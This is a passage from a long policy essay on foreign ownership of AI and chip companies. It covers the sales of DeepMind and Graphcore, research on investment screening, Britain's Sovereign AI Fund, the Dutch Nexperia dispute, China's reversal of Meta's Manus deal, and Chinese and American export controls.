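The sale helped create Ineffable, because Silver made his reputation at a laboratory that Google paid for. A veto in 2014 would have kept Google from owning DeepMind, but it would probably have left Britain with a smaller laboratory for at least several years, and perhaps with fewer researchers able to raise a billion dollars.

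### Graphcore raised money but found few customers

Graphcore, a Bristol chip designer founded in 2016, shows that capital alone does not make a strong domestic firm. It raised about $700 million from investors that included Microsoft, BMW and Sequoia, and in December 2020 they valued it at almost $2.8 billion. In 2022 it had sales of only $2.7 million and lost about $205 million.

Graphcore's chip stored data beside the processing cores, which made the memory very fast but small. The second version held about 0.9 gigabytes. Large language models can need hundreds of gigabytes, so customers had to use slower external memory or divide a model among many chips. They also had to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. In 2023 the company closed most of its business in China and blamed American export controls.

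That year Graphcore's chief executive, Nigel Toon, asked the government to spend part of a £900 million supercomputing budget on British chips. The national supercomputer in Bristol, Graphcore's home city, uses Nvidia's chips. The advance purchase commitment of 2026 offers Graphcore's successors the kind of help Toon wanted, but a single public customer could not have covered Graphcore's losses for long.

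Graphcore warned in its 2022 accounts that it needed new funding to continue. SoftBank bought it in July 2024 for a reported sum of about $600 million, less than investors had put in. If ministers had blocked the sale, Graphcore would probably have closed or sold its technology for even less. A veto in 2020, when investors still had confidence in the company, would have left it with money but the same difficulty in finding customers.

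Graphcore still has its headquarters in Bristol and now designs chips as part of SoftBank. In October 2025 it announced that it would invest up to £1 billion in India over ten years and create 500 jobs in Bengaluru. The sale therefore saved a British design team, but some of the company's growth will be abroad.

The Next Web's *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* lists Graphcore among Britain's losses, along with Alphawave, which the American company Qualcomm bought for $2.4 billion in 2025. Alphawave designs technology that moves data quickly between chips. It had its headquarters and stock market listing in London, but it was founded in Toronto and much of its engineering was outside Britain. Britain therefore lost a listed technology company, but much less of a domestic engineering base than the list implies.

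### A firm that refused and a firm that sold

In March 2025 the South Korean chip designer FuriosaAI turned down an offer of about $800 million from Meta. Four months later it raised $125 million at a valuation of roughly $735 million, and LG agreed to use its chips for AI. FuriosaAI therefore had an important customer at home and willing investors, including state-owned Korean banks, while Graphcore had neither by 2024. The new valuation was slightly below Meta's offer, so by mid-2025 refusing it had kept FuriosaAI independent but had not made its owners richer. The company still relied on TSMC to make its chips.

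FuriosaAI's own leaders made that decision. Founders are most likely to refuse an offer when they expect to do well without it, but a government veto would also stop founders who want to sell because they are running out of money. We can therefore learn little from FuriosaAI's case about what happens to a firm that a government forces to stay independent.

Israel had a very different experience. In 2020 Nvidia paid about $7 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli company whose equipment connects computers in data centres. By late 2025 Nvidia employed around 5,000 people in Israel, roughly twice as many as Mellanox had there when it was sold, and planned a new campus for up to 10,000. Mellanox had sales of $1.3 billion in 2019. Nvidia's networking business, which grew out of Mellanox, sold about $8 billion of equipment in a single quarter of 2025.

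Mellanox might have grown quickly without Nvidia, since every large AI data centre needs fast networking. However, Nvidia could design its accelerators and Mellanox's equipment to work together and sell them to the same customers. Mellanox was also profitable, and its engineers had knowledge that Nvidia could not easily have replicated in California. Israel gained jobs and tax revenue, but not bargaining power, because Nvidia and the American government decide who can buy the products.

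### What famous cases leave out

DeepMind and Graphcore are not a fair sample of start-ups with foreign buyers. People write about DeepMind because it became important after the sale, and about Graphcore because it had once seemed likely to rival Nvidia. Hardly anyone remembers a company that refused an offer and then ran out of money, or one whose new owner closed it. The famous cases can show that a foreign owner may expand a local workforce, for example, but not how often this happens.

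A different choice of company can also give the opposite impression. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) describes Kateeva, an American company that made printing equipment for manufacturing screens. American venture capitalists had become less willing to fund expensive hardware, so in 2016 Kateeva raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including two large display makers. The investment kept Kateeva going, but its founders and senior engineers later began to leave. Some of its manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to move to China, and the United States lost much of what the company had built.

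No government vetoed a sale in any of these cases, so they are not direct evidence of what a veto would do. They also do not cover a veto's effect on other companies, whose investors may change their plans when they see a government refuse a foreign buyer.

### Why one blocked sale can affect other firms

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies and usually make their money when a company lists on a stock exchange or a larger company buys it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fund can buy a stake in a British chip start-up for £10 million. It sees a 10 percent chance that the start-up will list, making the stake worth £50 million, and a 30 percent chance that a foreign company will buy it, making the stake worth £25 million. Otherwise the fund loses its whole investment. The possible listing adds £5 million to the stake's expected value and the possible sale adds £7.5 million.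 The total of £12.5 million is more than the stake's price, so the fund invests.

If the government bans foreign buyers and the best domestic buyer would pay only £15 million for the stake, the stake's average value falls to £9.5 million and the fund doesn't invest. The start-up loses that funding years before anyone would make an offer for it.

But governments rarely block sales. If the fund expects a veto in only 1 percent of foreign takeovers, the stake's average value falls by £30,000. The fund would still invest unless the chance of a veto exceeded 83 percent. A low risk of a veto should therefore stop only investments that were barely worth making. If screening reduces funding by much more than that, investors must be greatly overestimating the risk or worrying about something else, such as legal costs and delays.

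### What studies of screening have found

Three studies have looked for these wider effects in much larger samples. *Shielding or Stifling* (He, Huang and Jia, 2025) studies young American firms in industries where the news had reported a blocked foreign takeover. *Investment Screening and Venture Capital* (Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna, 2025) counts cross-border investments in European start-ups. *Essays in Venture Capital and Corporate Finance* (Paine) examines the 2018 American law that extended screening to some minority stakes.

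| Study | Sample | Comparison | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 2,118 venture-backed American firms, 2008–2017 | Industries with a reported blocked deal and other sensitive industries | 18% fewer patents |
| Eichenauer and colleagues | Cross-border venture deals in Europe, 2007 to early 2020 | Sectors and pairs of countries with and without screening, before and after it began | 21% fewer deals |
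| Paine | American start-ups before and after the 2018 law | Industries more and less affected by the law | 10% fewer start-ups funded |

The results of He and colleagues are striking because most of the firms had never received a foreign offer. The fall lasted about three years and was largest, at around 26 percent, in the technologies each firm knew best. Other researchers also cited the remaining patents in those fields less often. The firms moved into new fields, but quality did not immediately improve.

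However, the study's 18 percent estimate relies on only 12 takeovers, including some that the companies abandoned during the government's review. He and colleagues found these deals in news reports and assigned them to 14 broad industry groups. Anything else that harmed those groups at the same time could look like an effect of screening. They limited this problem by comparing firms of similar age and funding.

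In Europe, late-stage deals fell by 37 percent, while early-stage deals showed no clear change. Later rounds are larger, more often need foreign money, and come closer to the point when investors hope to sell. Governments prohibited only about 1 percent of the deals they screened, so Eichenauer and colleagues attribute much of the fall to uncertainty and extra costs. They mention an Austrian maker of children's electric toothbrushes that had to go through a review when a Japanese company bought it.

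The estimate for Britain needs more caution. Eichenauer and colleagues calculate that Britain would have had about 860 more cross-border deals without screening, but they use an average effect across Europe, and their main analysis stops in early 2020, almost two years before the present British law took effect. The effect also varied with the investor's home country. They estimate that deals involving investors from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by about 59 percent. Deals with only OECD investors fell by about 18 percent, a statistically weak result. But late-stage deals with OECD investors fell by about 36 percent in the quarterly data, which is a concern for British AI firms that raise large sums from Americans.

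Paine's study helps explain how screening can affect investors it does not target. After the 2018 law, Chinese venture firms funded 39 percent fewer start-ups in the affected industries. They had taken part in only about 10 percent of funding rounds, so their withdrawal alone would explain a fall of around 4 percent in the total. The total fell by 10 percent because American investors who had worked with them also cut back. Few others replaced them, since venture capitalists specialise and tend to invest with partners they know. The start-ups that received a first round were also less innovative on average, judging by the text of their websites.

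None of the three projects measures how many people decided not to found a company. The evidence on what investors can expect when they sell is mixed. *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment* reports that American refusals of foreign takeovers deter foreign bids for similar firms and lower those firms' share values. Eichenauer and colleagues cite a French study that also found lower share values, but another study, of five American refusals, found that domestic competitors' shares rose by about 2 percent. Competitors might gain because the refusal denies their rival a rich new owner.

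Screening can also protect technology. Paine and colleagues cite evidence that after a foreign company invested in an American start-up, inventors in the investor's country filed more patents in the same field. The effect was two to three times larger than average when the investor was Chinese. After the 2018 law, Chinese biotechnology start-ups fell further behind American ones that had the same Chinese investors. In one economic model they discuss, tighter limits are worthwhile if technology leaks do damage to security worth as much as 2.3 percent of national income, but looser limits are better if the damage is modest.

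This argument for screening is much stronger for Kateeva than for DeepMind or Graphcore, whose buyers came from allied countries. Britain might still worry about depending on an American or Japanese owner, but the studies do not measure the benefit of avoiding that dependence.

### The Sovereign AI Fund

Britain has responded with a £500 million public fund. Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, said it would combine "the speed of venture with the strength of the nation state". An investment committee chooses the companies without ministers' involvement. Besides buying shares, the fund offers free time on public supercomputers, visa decisions within one working day and help with the legal costs of becoming a British company. Some companies have given it an early option to invest when they next raise money.

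By the end of July 2026 the fund had bought shares in five companies and supported 11 in total, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. A company can qualify without British owners if its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large share of its staff are in Britain.

The fund is small compared with the amounts AI firms now raise and spend. The table converts dollars at June's exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound.

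| Funding or spending | Amount | Share of the £500 million fund |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffable's first round, April 2026 | £826 million | 165% |
| Fractile's $720 million round, November 2026 | £541 million | 108% |
| All the money Graphcore raised | about £526 million | 105% |
| DeepMind's loss in 2019 | £477 million | 95% |
| OLIX's first large round, early 2026 | £165 million | 33% |
| Fractile's earlier $220 million round, by June 2026 | £165 million | 33% |

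If the fund provided 5 percent of each round, it could support 18 rounds as large as Fractile's in November, or about 60 the size of Fractile's earlier one. Such small stakes would not let it stop a sale. In Britain, shareholders with more than 25 percent of the votes can block some major decisions, including one common type of takeover, but at Ineffable's April valuation that stake would cost about £960 million. The fund could instead ask for a contractual veto in return for its money, though founders with other willing investors might refuse. Ministers can already block a sale on national security grounds without owning any shares.

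Public money may do more good by giving founders less reason to sell. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) found that during the US-China trade war, private Chinese funds invested less in the affected industries, partly because they had less chance of selling their stakes. Government funds kept investing at the same rate and gave more follow-on money to technology firms. But China has far more public venture capital than Britain, and state funds elsewhere have a poor record. Paine and colleagues quote the economist Josh Lerner, who found "dozens, even hundreds" of failures for each effective government programme.

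The British fund also concentrates on early-stage companies, whereas screening in Europe mainly reduced late-stage investment. Ineffable and Fractile could attract very large sums from abroad while still young. A less famous company might get its first £10 million from the fund and then struggle to raise £200 million for a factory order or a large computing contract, which is when a foreign offer would be hardest to refuse.

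## Nexperia and Manus: what happened when governments took control back

Britain let foreign companies buy Arm, DeepMind and Graphcore, so those sales don't show what happens when a government intervenes. The Netherlands did intervene in September 2025, when it restricted the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, which has plants in Europe and Asia. China did so in April 2026, when it ordered Meta to give up Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore before Meta bought it.

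Nexperia makes basic, standardised chips that help run a car's headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes, rather than AI processors. But like the makers of AI accelerators, it spreads its production over several countries, so its case is a good test of how much a government gains by controlling a chip company's headquarters.

### Nexperia's owner and its plants

Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and began as part of Philips Semiconductors. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it indirectly since 2019, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, also became Nexperia's chief executive. Britain was wary of this arrangement before the Dutch were, and in 2022 it used investment screening to block Nexperia's bid for Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chipmaker.

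To make a basic chip, a wafer plant prints circuits on a disc of silicon, and an assembly plant then cuts up the disc, packages each chip and tests it. Nexperia makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester. It packages chips in Dongguan and Wuxi in China, and in Malaysia and the Philippines. Dongguan handled about 70 percent of shipments before the dispute, the head of Nexperia's Chinese business says in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

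### The Dutch order of 30 September 2025

The Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, acted under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. It lets ministers give orders to secure goods the country might need in an emergency, for example by forbidding a company to move them or use them up. Karremans forbade Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide to change their assets, intellectual property, business operations or staff for a year. Investment screening would not have helped him, because nobody was buying the company.

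The Dutch government said that Zhang had improperly moved production assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. According to Loyens & Loeff, the minister stated in his memorandum that Zhang owned this entity and that it was not affiliated with Nexperia. Karremans feared that Europe would be unable to get Nexperia's chips in an emergency and would lose important know-how.

The minister did not take any shares or remove anyone, although news reports often call the intervention a seizure. Members of Nexperia's own board brought a separate case to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes. In October the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under the control of an administrator. The government says it had no part in these decisions.

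The Netherlands was also under American pressure. US officials had told the Dutch government that Zhang should go if Nexperia was to avoid trade restrictions, according to a court filing described in ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia and upholds Chinese CEO's suspension* (2026). The Dutch government wanted Nexperia exempted from the American "Affiliates Rule", which extends export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on a US blacklist. It is unclear how much this pressure influenced Karremans.

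Wingtech says the order took it by surprise. Its lawyers described Zhang as a successful businessman trying to guide Nexperia through geopolitical trouble. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber kept him suspended and ordered a formal investigation. The judges found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly. They also saw signs that, under the threat of sanctions, Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues, and that Nexperia had stopped honoring agreements with the Dutch ministry. They have not yet decided whether this was mismanagement, so the serious allegations behind the Dutch order remain unproven. Wingtech expects the investigation to clear it.

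### China's export ban

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Honda had to stop making some vehicles, and carmakers including Mercedes-Benz scrambled to find other suppliers.

This was a lot of disruption for a company with 9.8 percent of its markets by value. If its share of chips is roughly the same, the loss of Dongguan removed about 7 percent of the supply, and all the other plants together would have had to make about 7.4 percent more to replace it. They could probably do that eventually, but not within weeks, and a carmaker cannot finish a car without the chips. Suddenly losing a small supplier can therefore do great harm for a short time, even when that supplier has little lasting leverage.

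China lifted the ban after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order, citing constructive talks with China and its steps to restore supplies. Nexperia must still tell the minister about any transfer of production resources or knowledge between its sites.

The Dutch government had started the dispute, but a deal between the United States and China brought the breakthrough on exports. The Dutch also had little to offer China in return for a steady supply. Wingtech wanted control of Nexperia back, and the minister could not return it because the court's measures stayed in force after he suspended his own.

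### Why control in Nijmegen did not reach Dongguan

Nexperia's Dutch parent company owns the Chinese subsidiaries, so whoever controls the parent has the right to decide who runs the Dongguan plant. To exercise that right, the parent needs the local managers to follow its instructions, or a Chinese court to make them if they refuse. It also needs Chinese officials to let the finished chips leave the country.

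Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen could not count on any of its Chinese subsidiaries. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the officials a Dutch court appointed to oversee the company say that Wingtech and local managers have in effect separated those subsidiaries from the rest of the group, and that Wingtech now controls them.

Nexperia's Dutch headquarters kept control of its wafer plants, which are in Germany and Britain, presumably because neither government had any reason to object. A company can control a plant far from its headquarters as long as the host country accepts the owner's legal rights. China was never likely to help a Dutch court take control away from a Chinese owner.

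Dongguan still depended on the headquarters for wafers, because the Chinese plants had none of their own. The standoff interrupted those shipments too, so each half of the company was short of what the other made.

| | Nexperia outside China | Nexperia China |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Hamburg and Manchester | None at first |
| Packaging | Malaysia and the Philippines: at most 30% of earlier shipments | Dongguan and Wuxi: at least 70% |
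| Replacement | More capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, and outside manufacturers | Wafers from Chinese manufacturers |

In the bargaining model of Clayton and colleagues, a buyer with a poor outside option has to accept the supplier's demands. Each half of Nexperia set about replacing the other, even though both had poor outside options, which might have led them to settle quickly.

### Two supply chains

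Nexperia China began looking for alternative wafers in the last quarter of 2025. By the end of March 2026 it had brought in a new production process with Chinese manufacturers, and it gradually started early production in July and August. Its head expects the three main product lines to have a fully domestic supply chain by the end of the year. The Wuxi plant is also trying out products that Nexperia used to package in Malaysia and the Philippines.

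The Chinese business has even cut some prices. It attributes this to its new 12-inch wafers, which it says yield 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips as the older 8-inch ones. Most of that increase comes from the larger wafer's area, which is 2.25 times as great. An undivided Nexperia could have made the same change, so the lower prices are not a benefit of splitting the company, though the dispute may have hastened the switch. These claims come from a manager who has an incentive to sound confident.

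The rest of the company had the larger shortfall. Its plants in Malaysia and the Philippines would need to more than triple their output to match the whole group's earlier shipments, or Nexperia would have to pay outside manufacturers to make up the difference. Industry sources told Yicai Global that some competitors are probably expanding because they have taken customers from Nexperia China, although demand from AI is also rising.

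### Dutch courts against Chinese courts

Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from its owner, Wingtech. It alleges that Wingtech and three other defendants disrupted its business by setting up a competing supply chain in China, Li (2026) reported in early November in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*.

Wingtech has gone to court in Dongguan. It wants the Dutch investigation called off or, failing that, all the shares in Nexperia's parent company free of charge. In August the court froze Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan, roughly $300 million.

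On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw those two demands within seven days and not to obstruct Nexperia's partnerships, financing or expansion. According to Wingtech, breaching most of these obligations carries fines of €5 million per day or per violation, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. The fines may not deter it, because the maximum is less than Nexperia earns in a year before one-off items, and Wingtech is fighting for the whole company.

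The same ruling lets the court-appointed officials ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials have already proposed a structure called "Two Circles", in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of the rest. Wingtech rejected this as "expropriation" and discrimination against Chinese investors. The officials say they are not preparing to sell a majority stake and do not want to divide the company, though it is already divided in practice.

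They also argue that giving control back to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia's business, because several major countries are introducing export controls and other policies that could affect it. Other governments may restrict a firm because of who owns it, even if its products and plants stay the same, a concern that did not arise with Arm or DeepMind.

### What the dispute cost, and what it may have saved

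Nexperia recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, nearly three times its operating income of about $414 million before those losses, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The total includes $308 million from removing five Chinese subsidiaries from the accounts and a $448 million reduction in goodwill, the amount a company pays for a business above the value of its separate assets.

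Much of this is a change in the company's stated value rather than money it paid out. Its operations still brought in $444 million of cash, and revenue fell by only about 1 percent, to $2.04 billion. But only the last three months of 2025 came after the Dutch order, so the 2026 results will be a better measure of the damage.

Karremans wanted to keep production and knowledge in Europe. The Hamburg and Manchester plants are still run from a European headquarters. If the investigation confirms that Zhang was moving assets out, the Dutch intervention may have saved the plants, though nobody can yet say how likely their loss was. The minister acted to protect Europe's chip supply in a future emergency, but China's response caused a shortage within weeks. The dispute also gave Nexperia's Chinese business a strong reason to stop buying European wafers, which is a loss for the plants he was trying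 to protect.

### Manus leaves China

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Its founders developed the technology in China and launched the product in March 2025. The agent runs on Western AI models rather than one built by Manus, according to Crellin (2026) in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

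A month after the launch, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued Manus's parent company at $500 million. The US Treasury then investigated whether the deal broke US restrictions on investing in sensitive Chinese technology. The Miami Herald's *China's Meta backlash renders Manus Model ‘officially dead'* reports that officials asked whether Communist Party members had visited Manus's offices and whether its agent used Chinese models. The scrutiny held back Manus's attempt to train its own small model from Chinese open-source models. As its costs rose, Manus had to look for a buyer.

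In July 2025 Manus moved its staff to Singapore. This got around American limits on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on moving intellectual property and capital abroad. Officials in Beijing were alarmed but eventually agreed, on condition that Manus keep close ties with the Chinese industry, according to people familiar with the matter. In December Meta bought the company for about $2 billion, four times its value in April. Meta said Manus would no longer have any Chinese ownership and would close its operations in China.

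American policy therefore helped push Manus out of China and towards an American owner. The US government questioned Benchmark's minority stake in Manus but did not stop Meta from buying the whole company.

### How China undid a completed sale

China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus under the rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March the authorities summoned two of the three founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing for questioning and barred them from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *Meta has cut Manus off from its internal systems* (2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the investment and told the parties to undo it, in a one-sentence decision that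 gave no reasons.

China had never used its security review of foreign investment to reverse a completed deal before Meta's purchase of Manus. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an analysis by the law firm O'Melveny, argues that officials probably chose this tool because it let them undo the sale without the long review, evidence of harm and published reasons that competition law requires. Export controls and data rules can restrict what leaves the country, but they do not allow officials to undo a sale. The order also referred to the Manus "project" instead of naming a company, apparently so that it would apply wherever the company was registered.

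Even so, an order from Beijing could not by itself transfer an American-owned business in Singapore. China's power over the two founders was probably more useful, since Meta had bought Manus largely for its team. Meta insisted that the purchase had been legal, but within about six weeks it began separating the two companies.

### What China kept and what Meta kept

From the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus and Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In an internal memo, Meta told its employees to move their existing Manus projects onto Meta's systems and not to start new ones.

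Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again and delete data that certain users had created since 29 December (AsiaOne, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). Stanciuc's *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (2026) gives 24 August as the deletion date. By early September the original founders were running the company again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

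China got back a company with its founding team and mostly familiar investors. According to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars, Manus's parent raised more than US$500 million in October. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, with money from Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, all three of which had already received their share of Meta's payment. The company's reported value is twice what Meta paid, according to Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026).

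Meta lost the Manus product and team, but it had worked closely with both for about five months. Manus employees had joined its AI team and moved into its Singapore offices. Zhan Kai, a lawyer cited by Caixin, says Manus's own technology is in areas such as planning tasks, using outside tools and improving an agent's memory. Deleting customers' data doesn't remove whatever Meta's engineers learned about these methods.

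It is less clear what happened to the $2 billion. The founders had considered raising about $1 billion from investors to help buy Manus back at the price Meta paid, and then turning it into a Chinese joint venture that might list in Hong Kong.

The main effect of China's order may be on companies other than Manus. Vey-Sern Ling, a managing director at the bank Union Bancaire Privée, said Manus might not be a strategic technology for now, but expected the case to serve as a warning to start-ups that develop something more sensitive.

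### How founders and investors responded

The Miami Herald reported that several small companies were considering starting in Singapore or Silicon Valley "from day one" to obscure their Chinese roots. They would hire engineers in China only as a low-cost back office. If many companies did this, China would lose more than it would have lost with Manus, because the founders, the head office and the most valuable work would never have been in the country.

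O'Melveny warns that China may still claim authority over a firm based abroad if its core technology, founders or research have links to the mainland. A back office staffed by Chinese engineers could count as a link. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, writes that founders who stay in China give up American money and chips, while those who move abroad later risk Beijing's intervention when they try to sell or list the company.

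Other firms are separating their Chinese and American businesses. Chen Tianqiao, a billionaire who made his fortune in online games, has barred his companies from sharing information or code across the border and limited staff movement. Chinese fund managers have set up parallel funds so that American investors can stay out of industries where the US government restricts their investment. ZhenFund, one of Manus's backers, has done this for its latest fund.

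Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources who spoke within days of the April order, so it shows what people were planning, not what they did. Later events suggest that Chinese AI firms can manage without American buyers. Manus doubled its value in ten months. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Southern Window, reports that DeepSeek's latest funding round may reach 100 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion) and that Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027.

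But these are among the most famous AI companies in China during a boom. Studies of screening in Europe and the United States found that it reduced funding for ordinary start-ups too, and nobody has yet measured that effect in China. China has far more domestic capital for AI than Britain had for Graphcore, which should limit any loss of funding.

### New rules on money and companies leaving China

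The Manus order was one of several measures that limited foreign ownership of Chinese AI firms in 2026. By late April the authorities had told major firms, including ByteDance and Moonshot, not to take American capital without approval. They also told some AI and robotics firms, such as StepFun, to dismantle their offshore holding companies before listing in Hong Kong. Chinese start-ups had long used these holding companies to raise foreign money, and at least three investment firms were discussing with founders whether to dismantle them.

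New State Council rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July. 荣 describes them as a way to control a company's "body and equity", meaning where it is located and who owns it. According to The Next Web, regulators can use them against cross-border AI deals that involve technology, people or intellectual property of Chinese origin, wherever the company is registered. The Manus order relied on a broad reading of older rules, so the new ones at least give founders clearer warning.

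### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The banned group includes models trained on Chinese "core data" and AI that writes and mutates malicious code, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026). It also includes high-performing agents designed for defence and other highly sensitive uses.

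荣 gives the thresholds for needing a licence. The table shows some of them.

| Technology | A licence would be needed for |
|---|---|
| Large models | Core technology of a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, or with at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten |
| Agents | Technology that, for example, lets an agent use at least 200 outside tools and choose the right one 90% of the time |
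| Chips | Certain designs, for example for processors made at 14 nanometres or below |
| Computing clusters | Certain technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators |

Under the draft, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps, online software services and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let developers send requests to a model on someone else's servers. The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would get simpler licensing for open-source exports and for running their own computing centres abroad.

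Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but their open-source versions would be exempt. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. It would also be exempt, because anyone can already download it. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is closed and above the size threshold, so Baidu would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's machines. The rules would also apply when a company sells or licenses restricted technology abroad, or comes under foreign control. A company like Manus could therefore need permission before a sale if its agent met one of the thresholds.

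The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) also mentions protecting core technologies while staying open to trade. In *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees the draft partly as a response to Western sovereignty requirements, and Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, says access to technology is becoming more fragmented.

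The exemption for APIs could give China some leverage later. Foreign customers could come to depend on models that run on servers Chinese companies control, and China could then withhold access while the technology stayed in China. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne. But customers can switch to American models, or to Chinese ones they have already downloaded, so the threat would be fairly weak.

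The public consultation closed on 15 November. Until the final rules take effect, exporters must register certain technology transfers in advance.

### Plants, people and code

Nexperia and Manus differ in what each government was trying to hold on to.

| | Nexperia | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Government that acted | The Netherlands, where the headquarters is | China, where the founders built the product |
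| Main assets | Plants in five countries | People and code |
| What it could not get back | Control of the Chinese plants | What Meta had learned |
| Who could retaliate | China, through the plants on its territory | The United States, through the AI models Manus uses |
| Result by late 2026 | A firm in two parts | One firm, under its founders again |

A factory stays where it is, so the government of that country usually decides what happens to it. Code is easier to take abroad, and a copy can remain there even after the owner hands back the original. People are easier to move than a factory but harder to move than code. They take most of what they know with them when they leave, so China could recover much of Manus by keeping two of its founders in the country. Few democracies would stop a founder from travelling because of a company sale, so a British minister who wanted to keep an AI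 firm's engineers would have to make staying attractive.

China also faced less risk of retaliation than the Netherlands did. The United States could have cut off the Western models that Manus runs on, much as its order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models. But that would have hurt a small company that the US government had regarded as too Chinese for American investors. The Netherlands was vulnerable to retaliation through a plant that packaged most of Nexperia's chips, and carmakers in several countries were also hurt.

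Neither government gained much leverage over another state. The Dutch intervention may have prevented a loss, but it also split Nexperia, and headquarters lost some control over the Dongguan plant as Chinese manufacturers learned to supply its wafers. China kept Manus out of American ownership and frightened other founders, which increased its power over its own companies but not over the United States.

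The clearest use of leverage in either case was China's ban on exporting Nexperia's chips. The ban stopped car production within weeks, even though the Chinese government did not own Nexperia and the company's headquarters was in Europe. But its results were limited. The Dutch minister suspended his order, but a year later Zhang was still suspended and Wingtech still did not control the European business.

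An AI chip designer such as Graphcore or the fictional Larkfell faces both problems, because its most valuable people could leave and other companies make its chips abroad. A government that took control of its headquarters would also find it harder to replace a lost supplier than Nexperia China did. Nexperia China began making simple chips from local wafers in less than a year, but a designer of AI accelerators that lost access to TSMC's advanced packaging would have few alternatives.

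## Whether restricting access weakens a country's leverage over time

Nexperia China began replacing European wafers with local ones within a year of losing them. Supporters of open trade think American restrictions on AI technology will have the same effect on a much larger scale. Defenders of the restrictions reply that AI accelerators are far harder to replace than headlight chips, and that China will fall further behind while it tries to replace them.

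The two sides of this debate often have different customers in mind. The United States wants to slow China's AI development, so it may accept losing Chinese customers. It wants to keep Canada, Britain and Singapore as customers, and gains nothing if they turn to other suppliers.

### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia responded with slower chips that fell just under the limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) then tightened those limits. Its next major rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory.

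In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the "AI Diffusion Rule" as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the trained parameters of some closed models. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that industry and allied governments had protested.

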